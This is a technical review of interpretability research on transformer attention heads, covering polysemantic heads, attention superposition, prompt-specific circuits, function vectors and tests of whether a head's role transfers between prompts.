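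To test whether the three behaviours were really one function, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs where the head's output vector was longest and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They don't treat such clusters as proof, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. But together with the clear token patterns, the clusters made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

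Even a correctly identified behaviour can have unexpected limits. When the year in a fixed prompt was varied, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the analysis of individual examples had revealed any sign of a limit there.

The answer-selection head was harder to interpret. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had found a group of heads that help the model to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. Their method explains an attention score by dividing the residual stream at both tokens into features. If the features at the attending token are $f_i$, with activities $a_i$, and those at the attended token are $g_m$, with activities $b_m$, then, leaving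 out the constant and error terms,

$$q_t \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{i,m} a_i\, b_m\, (W_Q f_i) \cdot (W_K g_m)$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. For the multiple-choice question, an important pair joined a feature for being about to answer with a feature marking the correct option. Kamath and colleagues did not expect the heads they labelled to have only those roles in other text.

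Luger and colleagues found that the texts that most activated one of these heads included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head copied content from a token that the model had marked as relevant to its next output. Principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

The relevant features differed from one example to the next, so the head could still have had many similar-looking functions. But its key matrix brought these features close together, even though they were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. The line-width head treated years differently, since the features its weights matched most closely with a year feature were all about years.

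Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head follows one broad rule, but they examined only a handful of examples. Their description is also too vague to test properly, because almost any token that a head copies could count as "relevant content".

The third head had no earlier label. The tokens that gave or received most of its attention were mainly place names, with some names of people and sports teams, but the relation between them was unclear. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head attended to something that did not belong.

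A test of this idea used 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country most strongly to the foreign city, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's weights showed the same pattern. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign of the similarity.

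Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression, but many of the head's examples from ordinary text don't obviously fit. Some have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

That example fits the rule better than it first appeared to. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The low value for Zambia supports the rule, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about Ivory Coast also mattered. The 98% result is therefore good evidence for one mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the head's activity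 that mechanism explains.

### How a contrast can mislead in both directions

A head with several functions can look specialised if a researcher tests only one of them. The line-width head might look like a specialist in line lengths if its attention at newlines is compared between fixed-width and ordinary text. But its attention averaged over every token might be almost the same in both kinds of text, because it joins split words in both.

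The opposite mistake is to treat one abstract function as several specialised ones. On the prompts about Mary and John, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowered the score of the correct name, so it was labelled a "negative name mover". On repeated sequences, researchers had found "anti-induction heads", which lower the score of the token that induction would predict. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed that one rule could explain both behaviours. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and lowering its score leaves more probability for "war".

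They tested how much of the head's effect this rule explains by deleting everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

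$D_{\text{rule}}$ is the average change when only the rule remains, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the change when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The rule explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, and it covers much more of the head's behaviour than a label based on names or repeated sequences would.

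Intermediate cases are common. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found "general-purpose" heads that helped with different languages and grammatical relations. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs may share a component across tasks, which would point to one broad function, but it leaves the question for future work.

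The number of functions also depends on how finely a researcher divides them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. The 12 categories included the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 places back, and earlier occurrences of the current token. Excluding attention sinks, the median head had only 23% of its attention in its largest category, and just one head had nearly all of its attention in one category. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads had nearly all of their attention in the local family. But these categories mostly describe where a head attends, so a head that follows one abstract rule could attend at many distances and still look like a mixture.

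Ordinary text can also mislead, because a function that matters in a rare context may hardly show up in it. The answer-selection head's role in multiple-choice questions would have been difficult to find from its strongest examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) similarly reports that, in Gemma-2-2B, heads that can carry a task from one prompt to another were among those whose behaviour on generic text was easiest to predict from an average description. A search for unusual behaviour in generic text could easily miss them.

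Researchers therefore need to alternate between the two methods, using ordinary text to suggest functions that nobody thought to test and controlled contrasts to test each one. This became easier in June 2026, when Lin and Chanin announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). All the pages use text from the Pile, so they will miss functions that appear mainly in other kinds of text.

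### Functions spread over several heads

A function could also be divided among so many heads that no single head shows a clear difference. Suppose 16 heads each contribute more in a certain direction on questions than on statements, by 0.25 of that head's standard deviation between prompts. With 30 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.258 standard deviations, so a typical head's difference is only about one standard error.

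If the heads vary independently, their contributions add up to a difference of $16 \times 0.25 = 4$, and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The combined difference is one standard deviation, or 3.9 standard errors. The researcher could detect it, but only by knowing which 16 heads to combine and which direction to measure.

In a more extreme case, no number of prompts would reveal the difference if each head were studied separately. Suppose two heads each contribute +1 or −1 equally often on both questions and statements. Their signs always match on questions, giving a total of +2 or −2, and are always opposite on statements, giving a total of 0. Each head has the same distribution of contributions in both contexts, so the difference appears only when the two are examined together.

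Attention superposition is the idea that a model fits more functions into a layer than the layer has heads, by spreading some of them across several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together.

Some heads divide up a task without meeting this standard. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Gurnee and colleagues could predict the number of characters in a line from five first-layer heads ($R^2 = 0.93$), and more accurately from 11 heads in the first two layers ($R^2 = 0.97$). A separate group of heads detects the approaching end of a line. One of them produces similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, and others help distinguish these cases. Luger and colleagues don't count the line-breaking heads as superposition because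 a researcher can interpret each one separately.

The other evidence is suggestive. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* found that about 25% of its learned attention units were spread over several original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" by induction, was split almost equally between two heads in Pythia-160M, but both are induction heads, so they may simply be doing the same thing. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads in a small transformer that had the same attention patterns on average but often differed on individual sequences. Their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition.

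Toy models can also be ambiguous. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes how researchers reinterpreted an earlier two-head model. One head made a prediction, and the other cancelled it when it was inappropriate. Since each head had a clear task, the researchers no longer thought superposition was the best explanation.

### Features instead of heads

If one head can have several functions and one function can involve several heads, it may make more sense to study features. A sparse autoencoder trained on a whole layer can do this, because its features are not tied to a single head. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, the activity of feature $i$ is a sum of contributions from the heads, plus a constant:

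$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k + \text{constant}$$

Here $z_k$ is head $k$'s weighted sum of values and $w_{i,k}$ is the part of the autoencoder's input weights that applies to $z_k$. A researcher could compare a feature's activity between two contexts and then see which heads produced the difference. In the example of 16 heads with small contributions, the feature might differ clearly between the contexts even though no single head did. This would work only if the autoencoder had learned a suitable feature.

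Earlier work on the Mary and John prompts had found that induction heads passed on information about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what that information was. Kissane and colleagues found three features that suggested it was whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

They then tested this explanation without the autoencoder. At the token where the name is repeated, they replaced the outputs of the two layers containing the induction heads with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but kept the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, measured relative to removing the outputs. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%.

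Features also have drawbacks. When Kissane and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's attention outputs with the autoencoder's approximations, they recovered between 76% and 99% of the performance lost by zeroing those outputs, depending on the layer. The features therefore leave out some of what the heads do. Features are also far more numerous than heads, so there is more to interpret. The low-rank decomposition replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at each token. In 24 comparisons, automatic explanations of these units scored higher than explanations of autoencoder features in six cases and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

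A more basic difficulty, according to Luger and colleagues, is that each feature or unit learned by these methods writes in only one direction, while an attention head can write in many. A head that can copy any word needs a different output for each one, so these methods tend to split copying into separate features for "board", "you" and so on. The same happens with succession. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting so many small pieces a "complexity tax". For something like the answer-selection head, it could be hard to see the one rule that connects the pieces.

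The simpler outputs also don't explain why a unit attends where it does, since its queries and keys can still involve many directions at once. Because of softmax, a head can also attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if it is not. Analysing one pair of tokens at a time would miss that rule, since it depends on competition between tokens.

The functions of a polysemantic head may be easier to separate than those of a polysemantic neuron. A neuron in a multi-layer perceptron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by using other neurons. An attention head can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write in a different direction for each function, which lets later layers distinguish the functions without using other heads.

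The line-width head might be such a case, but Luger and colleagues have not established this. They suggest trying to build three heads, one each for years, split words and newlines, and checking whether their combined output reproduces the original head's output.

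## Whether a head keeps its role when the prompt changes

A head's role can depend on how a task is worded as well as on the task itself. The usual test case is indirect object identification, in which the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name of the recipient. *Interpretability in the Wild* explained GPT-2 Small's answers with a single circuit of 26 attention heads, divided into seven classes.

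The names can come in two orders. If A is the answer and B is the repeated name, this example has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, and the predicted "Mary"). Swapping the first two names gives BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model may process the two orders differently, even though a human reader would hardly notice the change.

### A separate circuit for every prompt

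Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, combined the two name orders with 15 wordings. In one wording two people are commuting together, in another two friends find an object, and in a third someone speaks instead of giving a gift ("Afterwards John said to"). They ran 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in total, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

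The tracing starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right name and works backwards to find out why each head attended where it did. The score that a head gives token $j$ when updating token $t$ is

$$q_t \cdot k_j = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x_t)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

The sum comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ into pairs of directions, $u_r$ and $v_r$, each pair with a strength $\sigma_r$. Because $x_t$ is the sum of everything earlier components have written, each piece of the score comes from one earlier component writing in one direction. Franco and colleagues call each piece a signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below 2.5 times an even share (0.125 if the head can attend to 20 tokens). The removed signals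 are the ones that made the head attend to that token. They then repeat the procedure on the heads that wrote those signals.

The resulting circuit is a set of connections, each labelled with the direction it uses. Franco and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index that Méloux and colleagues used, and then grouped the closest circuits.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two distinct groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, they didn't group cleanly by either property, and two circuits for the same wording were almost as far apart as any other two.

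The groups look more separate than the measured distances show them to be. According to an early version of the paper, two GPT-2 Small circuits with the same name order were on average 96 to 98% as far apart as two circuits chosen from the whole set. About half of all pairs share a name order, so same-order circuits were only about 6% closer than circuits with different orders. Circuits for prompts with the same wording were closer by a similar amount in GPT-2 Small and by more in Pythia-160M. Most of the variation between prompts therefore comes from something other than name order and wording.

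Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small keeps the same role in both name orders, copying the right name to the output, but the signals that direct its attention differ so much between the orders that their cosine similarity is negative. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching feature at the final "to", which led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the right name comes first, so this cue can't work, and the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure instead.

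The finding agrees with Kissane and colleagues' evidence that GPT-2 Small tracks whether a name came before or after "and". The descriptions of individual signals are less well supported. A statistical test checked whether each description fitted the text that activated its signal better than it fitted random text. 63% of GPT-2 Small's signals passed, but only 31% of Gemma's.

Franco and colleagues saw a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike (a correlation of 0.88 with genetic distance between the languages), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

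### What an average hides

Many earlier studies scored heads or connections by averaging over many prompts, often in several wordings. Suppose one head raises the right name's logit by 0.8 on ABBA prompts and not at all on BABA prompts, while another raises it by 0.4 on both. With equal numbers of each prompt, both heads average 0.4, so they rank equally even though the first helps with only one name order. A head that adds 0.6 in one order and subtracts 0.6 in the other averages zero and is left out of the circuit. The averaged circuit may not describe any actual prompt, because it combines parts that work on different ones.

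Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the same dependence on wording with a different method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). They scored each connection by its contribution as the input changed gradually from one sentence to its counterpart, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", where the verb has to change from plural to singular. They did this for 1,000 prompts per task and extracted a circuit for each prompt. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the wordings formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with wording in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, including indirect object identification.

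Some researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since no study can cover every possible wording. In one of their examples, they changed connections that favoured plural verbs on one prompt, and the same change favoured singular verbs on another. Training models with mostly zero weights, which makes circuits smaller, did not solve the problem. Circuits for different wordings overlapped more in these sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount in one of the cases tested.

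This conclusion applies to connections, and heads seem to be more stable. When Franco and colleagues compared the circuits only by the heads and multi-layer perceptrons they contained, the groups became less distinct. A model may therefore use many of the same heads for different wordings but connect them differently.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits of heads and perceptrons for six tasks in five models, and found that the circuits were highly consistent within most tasks. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, so the circuits were not specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few heads that the circuits shared had general-purpose roles. A researcher therefore has to compare heads across tasks as well as across wordings.

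### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. Their prompts gave a task either as an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or through examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They studied 17 simple tasks, and their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each head, they projected the output onto the vector of every word in the vocabulary and listed the ten highest-scoring words. If at least one of the ten named the task, such as "city" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms, they counted the head as a lexical task head for that prompt. They counted it as a lexical task head for a whole prompting style if it met this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

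On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. Head 25 in layer 16 promoted "cities" when the task was to name a capital, in both prompt styles, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. This head may follow one broad rule, naming the kind of answer required. If so, it would not be polysemantic.

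The 10% threshold is lenient, since a head that names the task on 90% of example prompts and 12% of instruction prompts would count as shared. Patching, which replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output from others, gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs on one style of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though related tasks share some of the heads.

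The inserted outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the explanation. They also can't represent a task that has no simple name, at least not in a way this method would detect.

Yang and colleagues found that the strength of the heads' outputs helps explain why some prompts fail. The outputs were stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly. In one failure, the examples were "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to complete "Bluesmobile:". The intended answer was the maker, Dodge, but North Korea is also a country, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like these weakened the outputs of the heads for the intended task and strengthened those of the heads for naming a product's country.

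These results mostly don't conflict with those of Franco and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compared what heads write, while Franco and colleagues compared the signals that determine where heads attend. Head 9.9 could seem to keep its role in the first comparison but not the second, since it writes the right name in both orders but receives different signals. The tasks and models also differ, so neither study shows how the other's heads would behave. The disagreement about instructions and examples themselves is more direct, and it involves a different way of choosing the heads.

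### A task state that transfers between prompts

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of a task, which can make the model perform that task in an unrelated prompt. To find it, they first ran the model on prompts with several correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. If $\bar{a}_h$ is head $h$'s average output, $\tilde{p}$ is a scrambled prompt and $y$ is the right answer, the head's score is the rise in probability:

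$$E_h = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ \text{output of } h \text{ set to } \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest scores, a set $H$:

$$v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h$$

Adding $v$ to the residual stream of a new prompt can trigger the task, even when the prompt has no examples or is an ordinary sentence unlike the original lists. The vectors often contained information about which words could be answers, such as city names, but this information alone did not reproduce their effect.

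In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to written instructions. As a baseline, they replaced each instruction with unrelated text to which the model assigned about the same probability. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

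However, the top 20 heads for instructions mostly differed from the top 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random lists of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so an overlap of four (20%) is well above chance but far below the 73% that Yang and colleagues reported.

The two studies selected heads by different criteria, so a head can count as shared under one and not the other. A head passes Yang and colleagues' test if it writes "cities" on both kinds of prompt, regardless of how much it affects the answer. Davidson and colleagues kept only the 20 heads with the largest effects.

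Different lists of heads don't necessarily mean different functions, either. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) selected heads for the same instructions twice, once with the patching score above and once with an estimate of how much each head's attention to the instruction's key words contributed to the answer. The two methods chose mostly different heads, yet either set could make the model perform the tasks to some degree, and the second set gave higher accuracy.

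Pham and colleagues also found that inserting each head's average output at that head worked better than adding the sum of these outputs at one layer, by up to 15.6 percentage points. They suggest that inserting the outputs head by head follows the model's own computation more closely.

### Four tests of a head's role

Function vectors keep their effect in a new context, which is stronger evidence than most claims about heads have. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence and tests the same heads for each.

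| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablates the head | The model relies on the head for this behaviour |
| Decodability | Trains a simple classifier to read the task from the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablates the head, then restores its original output at some of the tokens | The model needs the head's output at those tokens |
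| Cross-prompt transfer | Moves the head's output from one prompt into another that asks for a different operation | The output can carry the operation into a new context |

Quirke used three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions) and five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Questions about facts served as a further control. To find heads that mattered for one kind of problem more than the others, he calculated a selectivity score:

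$$s = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer on problems of kind $f$ after ablation. Subtracting the largest drop elsewhere is stricter than subtracting the average, because a head gets a low score if ablating it badly hurts performance on even one other kind of problem. For example, ablating five heads in Mistral lowered the log-probability by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and by 0.953 nats on another kind of problem, so the selectivity was −0.002 despite the large drop on arithmetic.

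The score still depends on which other problems the researcher includes and how the damage is measured. Head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen was selective for arithmetic when damage was measured by log-probability. But on a larger set of questions, scored only on whether the first token of the answer was right, the damage was 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and up to 10.0 elsewhere, mostly on clock times.

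### Moving "addition" into a subtraction prompt

In Qwen, clock-time problems looked like a promising case for a specialised head. These problems involve finding the time a given number of hours before or after another time. Ablating the five most selective heads together worsened performance by 1.875 nats on these problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind, a selectivity of 1.389.

The leading head was L0H0, the first head in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The model therefore needs this head while it processes the question, when it would have to recognise whether to add or subtract. Quirke also found that a classifier could usually identify the kind of problem from the combined outputs of the selected heads. L0H0 would need to carry information about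 whether to add or subtract, but his summary gives no accuracy for distinguishing the two using that head alone.

For the transfer test, suppose the source prompt asks for the time three hours after five o'clock, and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before five o'clock. The correct answers are eight and two. If L0H0 carries "addition", moving its state from the first prompt into the second should shift the model's answer from two towards eight.

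At first, this seemed to happen. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. But Quirke also moved the head's state between prompts that asked for the same operation. In this control, the state could not have introduced a new operation, yet the source answer rose by 1.338. The effect that depended on changing the operation was therefore

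$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129$$

If the head had carried addition, this difference should have been clearly positive. Answers that made no sense for the question also rose. In the control, where the operation stayed the same, the correct answer ranked first on 50% of prompts, down from 62.5%, so moving the state disrupted the model even without a change of operation.

Quirke concludes that the state carries broad information about the source prompt. This is plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the tokens themselves. The head can mix information about the words and numbers in the question, but it can't use the results of later computation. Copying its output at every prompt token may therefore copy information about the word "after" along with other information about the prompt.

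Repair is weaker evidence than transfer because restoring a head's own output puts back all the information it contained, whether that was the operation, the numbers or the format of the question. The repair succeeds in each case, so we can't tell from it which of these the model needed.

Other heads passed the repair test and then had almost no effect when moved. The table gives five of the results.

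| Model | Problems | Head | Damage repaired from prompt tokens | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama | Properties of numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparing numbers | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama | Comparing numbers | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral | Dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

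Values above 100% mean the model did slightly better after the repair than it had originally. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test from prompt tokens. None of them transferred an operation cleanly. Five had almost no effect or moved the answer in the wrong direction, and three had broad effects like L0H0's.

### What the failed transfers leave open

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. Quirke used 25 problems of each kind, in fixed wordings, so the heads might behave differently if the questions were rephrased. The head results also lack a full set of confidence intervals. This matters less for the heads with almost no effect than for L0H0, where the conclusion depends on comparing two large changes.

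A failed transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a successful one. To check this, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen prompts that didn't specify which comparison to make. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%, so the method can detect a state that supplies missing information. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector left the success rate at zero.

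The clock-time test resembles the second case because the target prompt contains the word "before". L0H0 could contribute to a representation of addition that is too weak to overcome that word. The result removes one reason to think the head carries information about addition, but it doesn't rule this out.

A second check used a small transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact state for the operation, and inserting that state overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs did not form such a state, so the method could not be tested on them. The successful test was also on the residual stream of a toy model rather than a single head in a large one.

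Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguished addition from subtraction in problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to change addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse, which puts the true rate for each below about 11% with 95% confidence. This makes it less likely that the failures came only from examining one head at a time. But Quirke had no state at the same layer that was known to transfer, and so couldn't confirm that the test would work there.

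Function vectors differ from the L0H0 experiment in ways that could explain their success. They combine many heads and average over many prompts, which removes most details of any particular question. They also work best when the new prompt leaves the task open. A closer comparison would average L0H0's output over many addition prompts with the same layout but different times, then insert that average into a prompt where a neutral word replaces "before" or "after". If addition answers then rose more than with an average from subtraction prompts, the head would carry some information about the operation, even if too little to override an explicit instruction.
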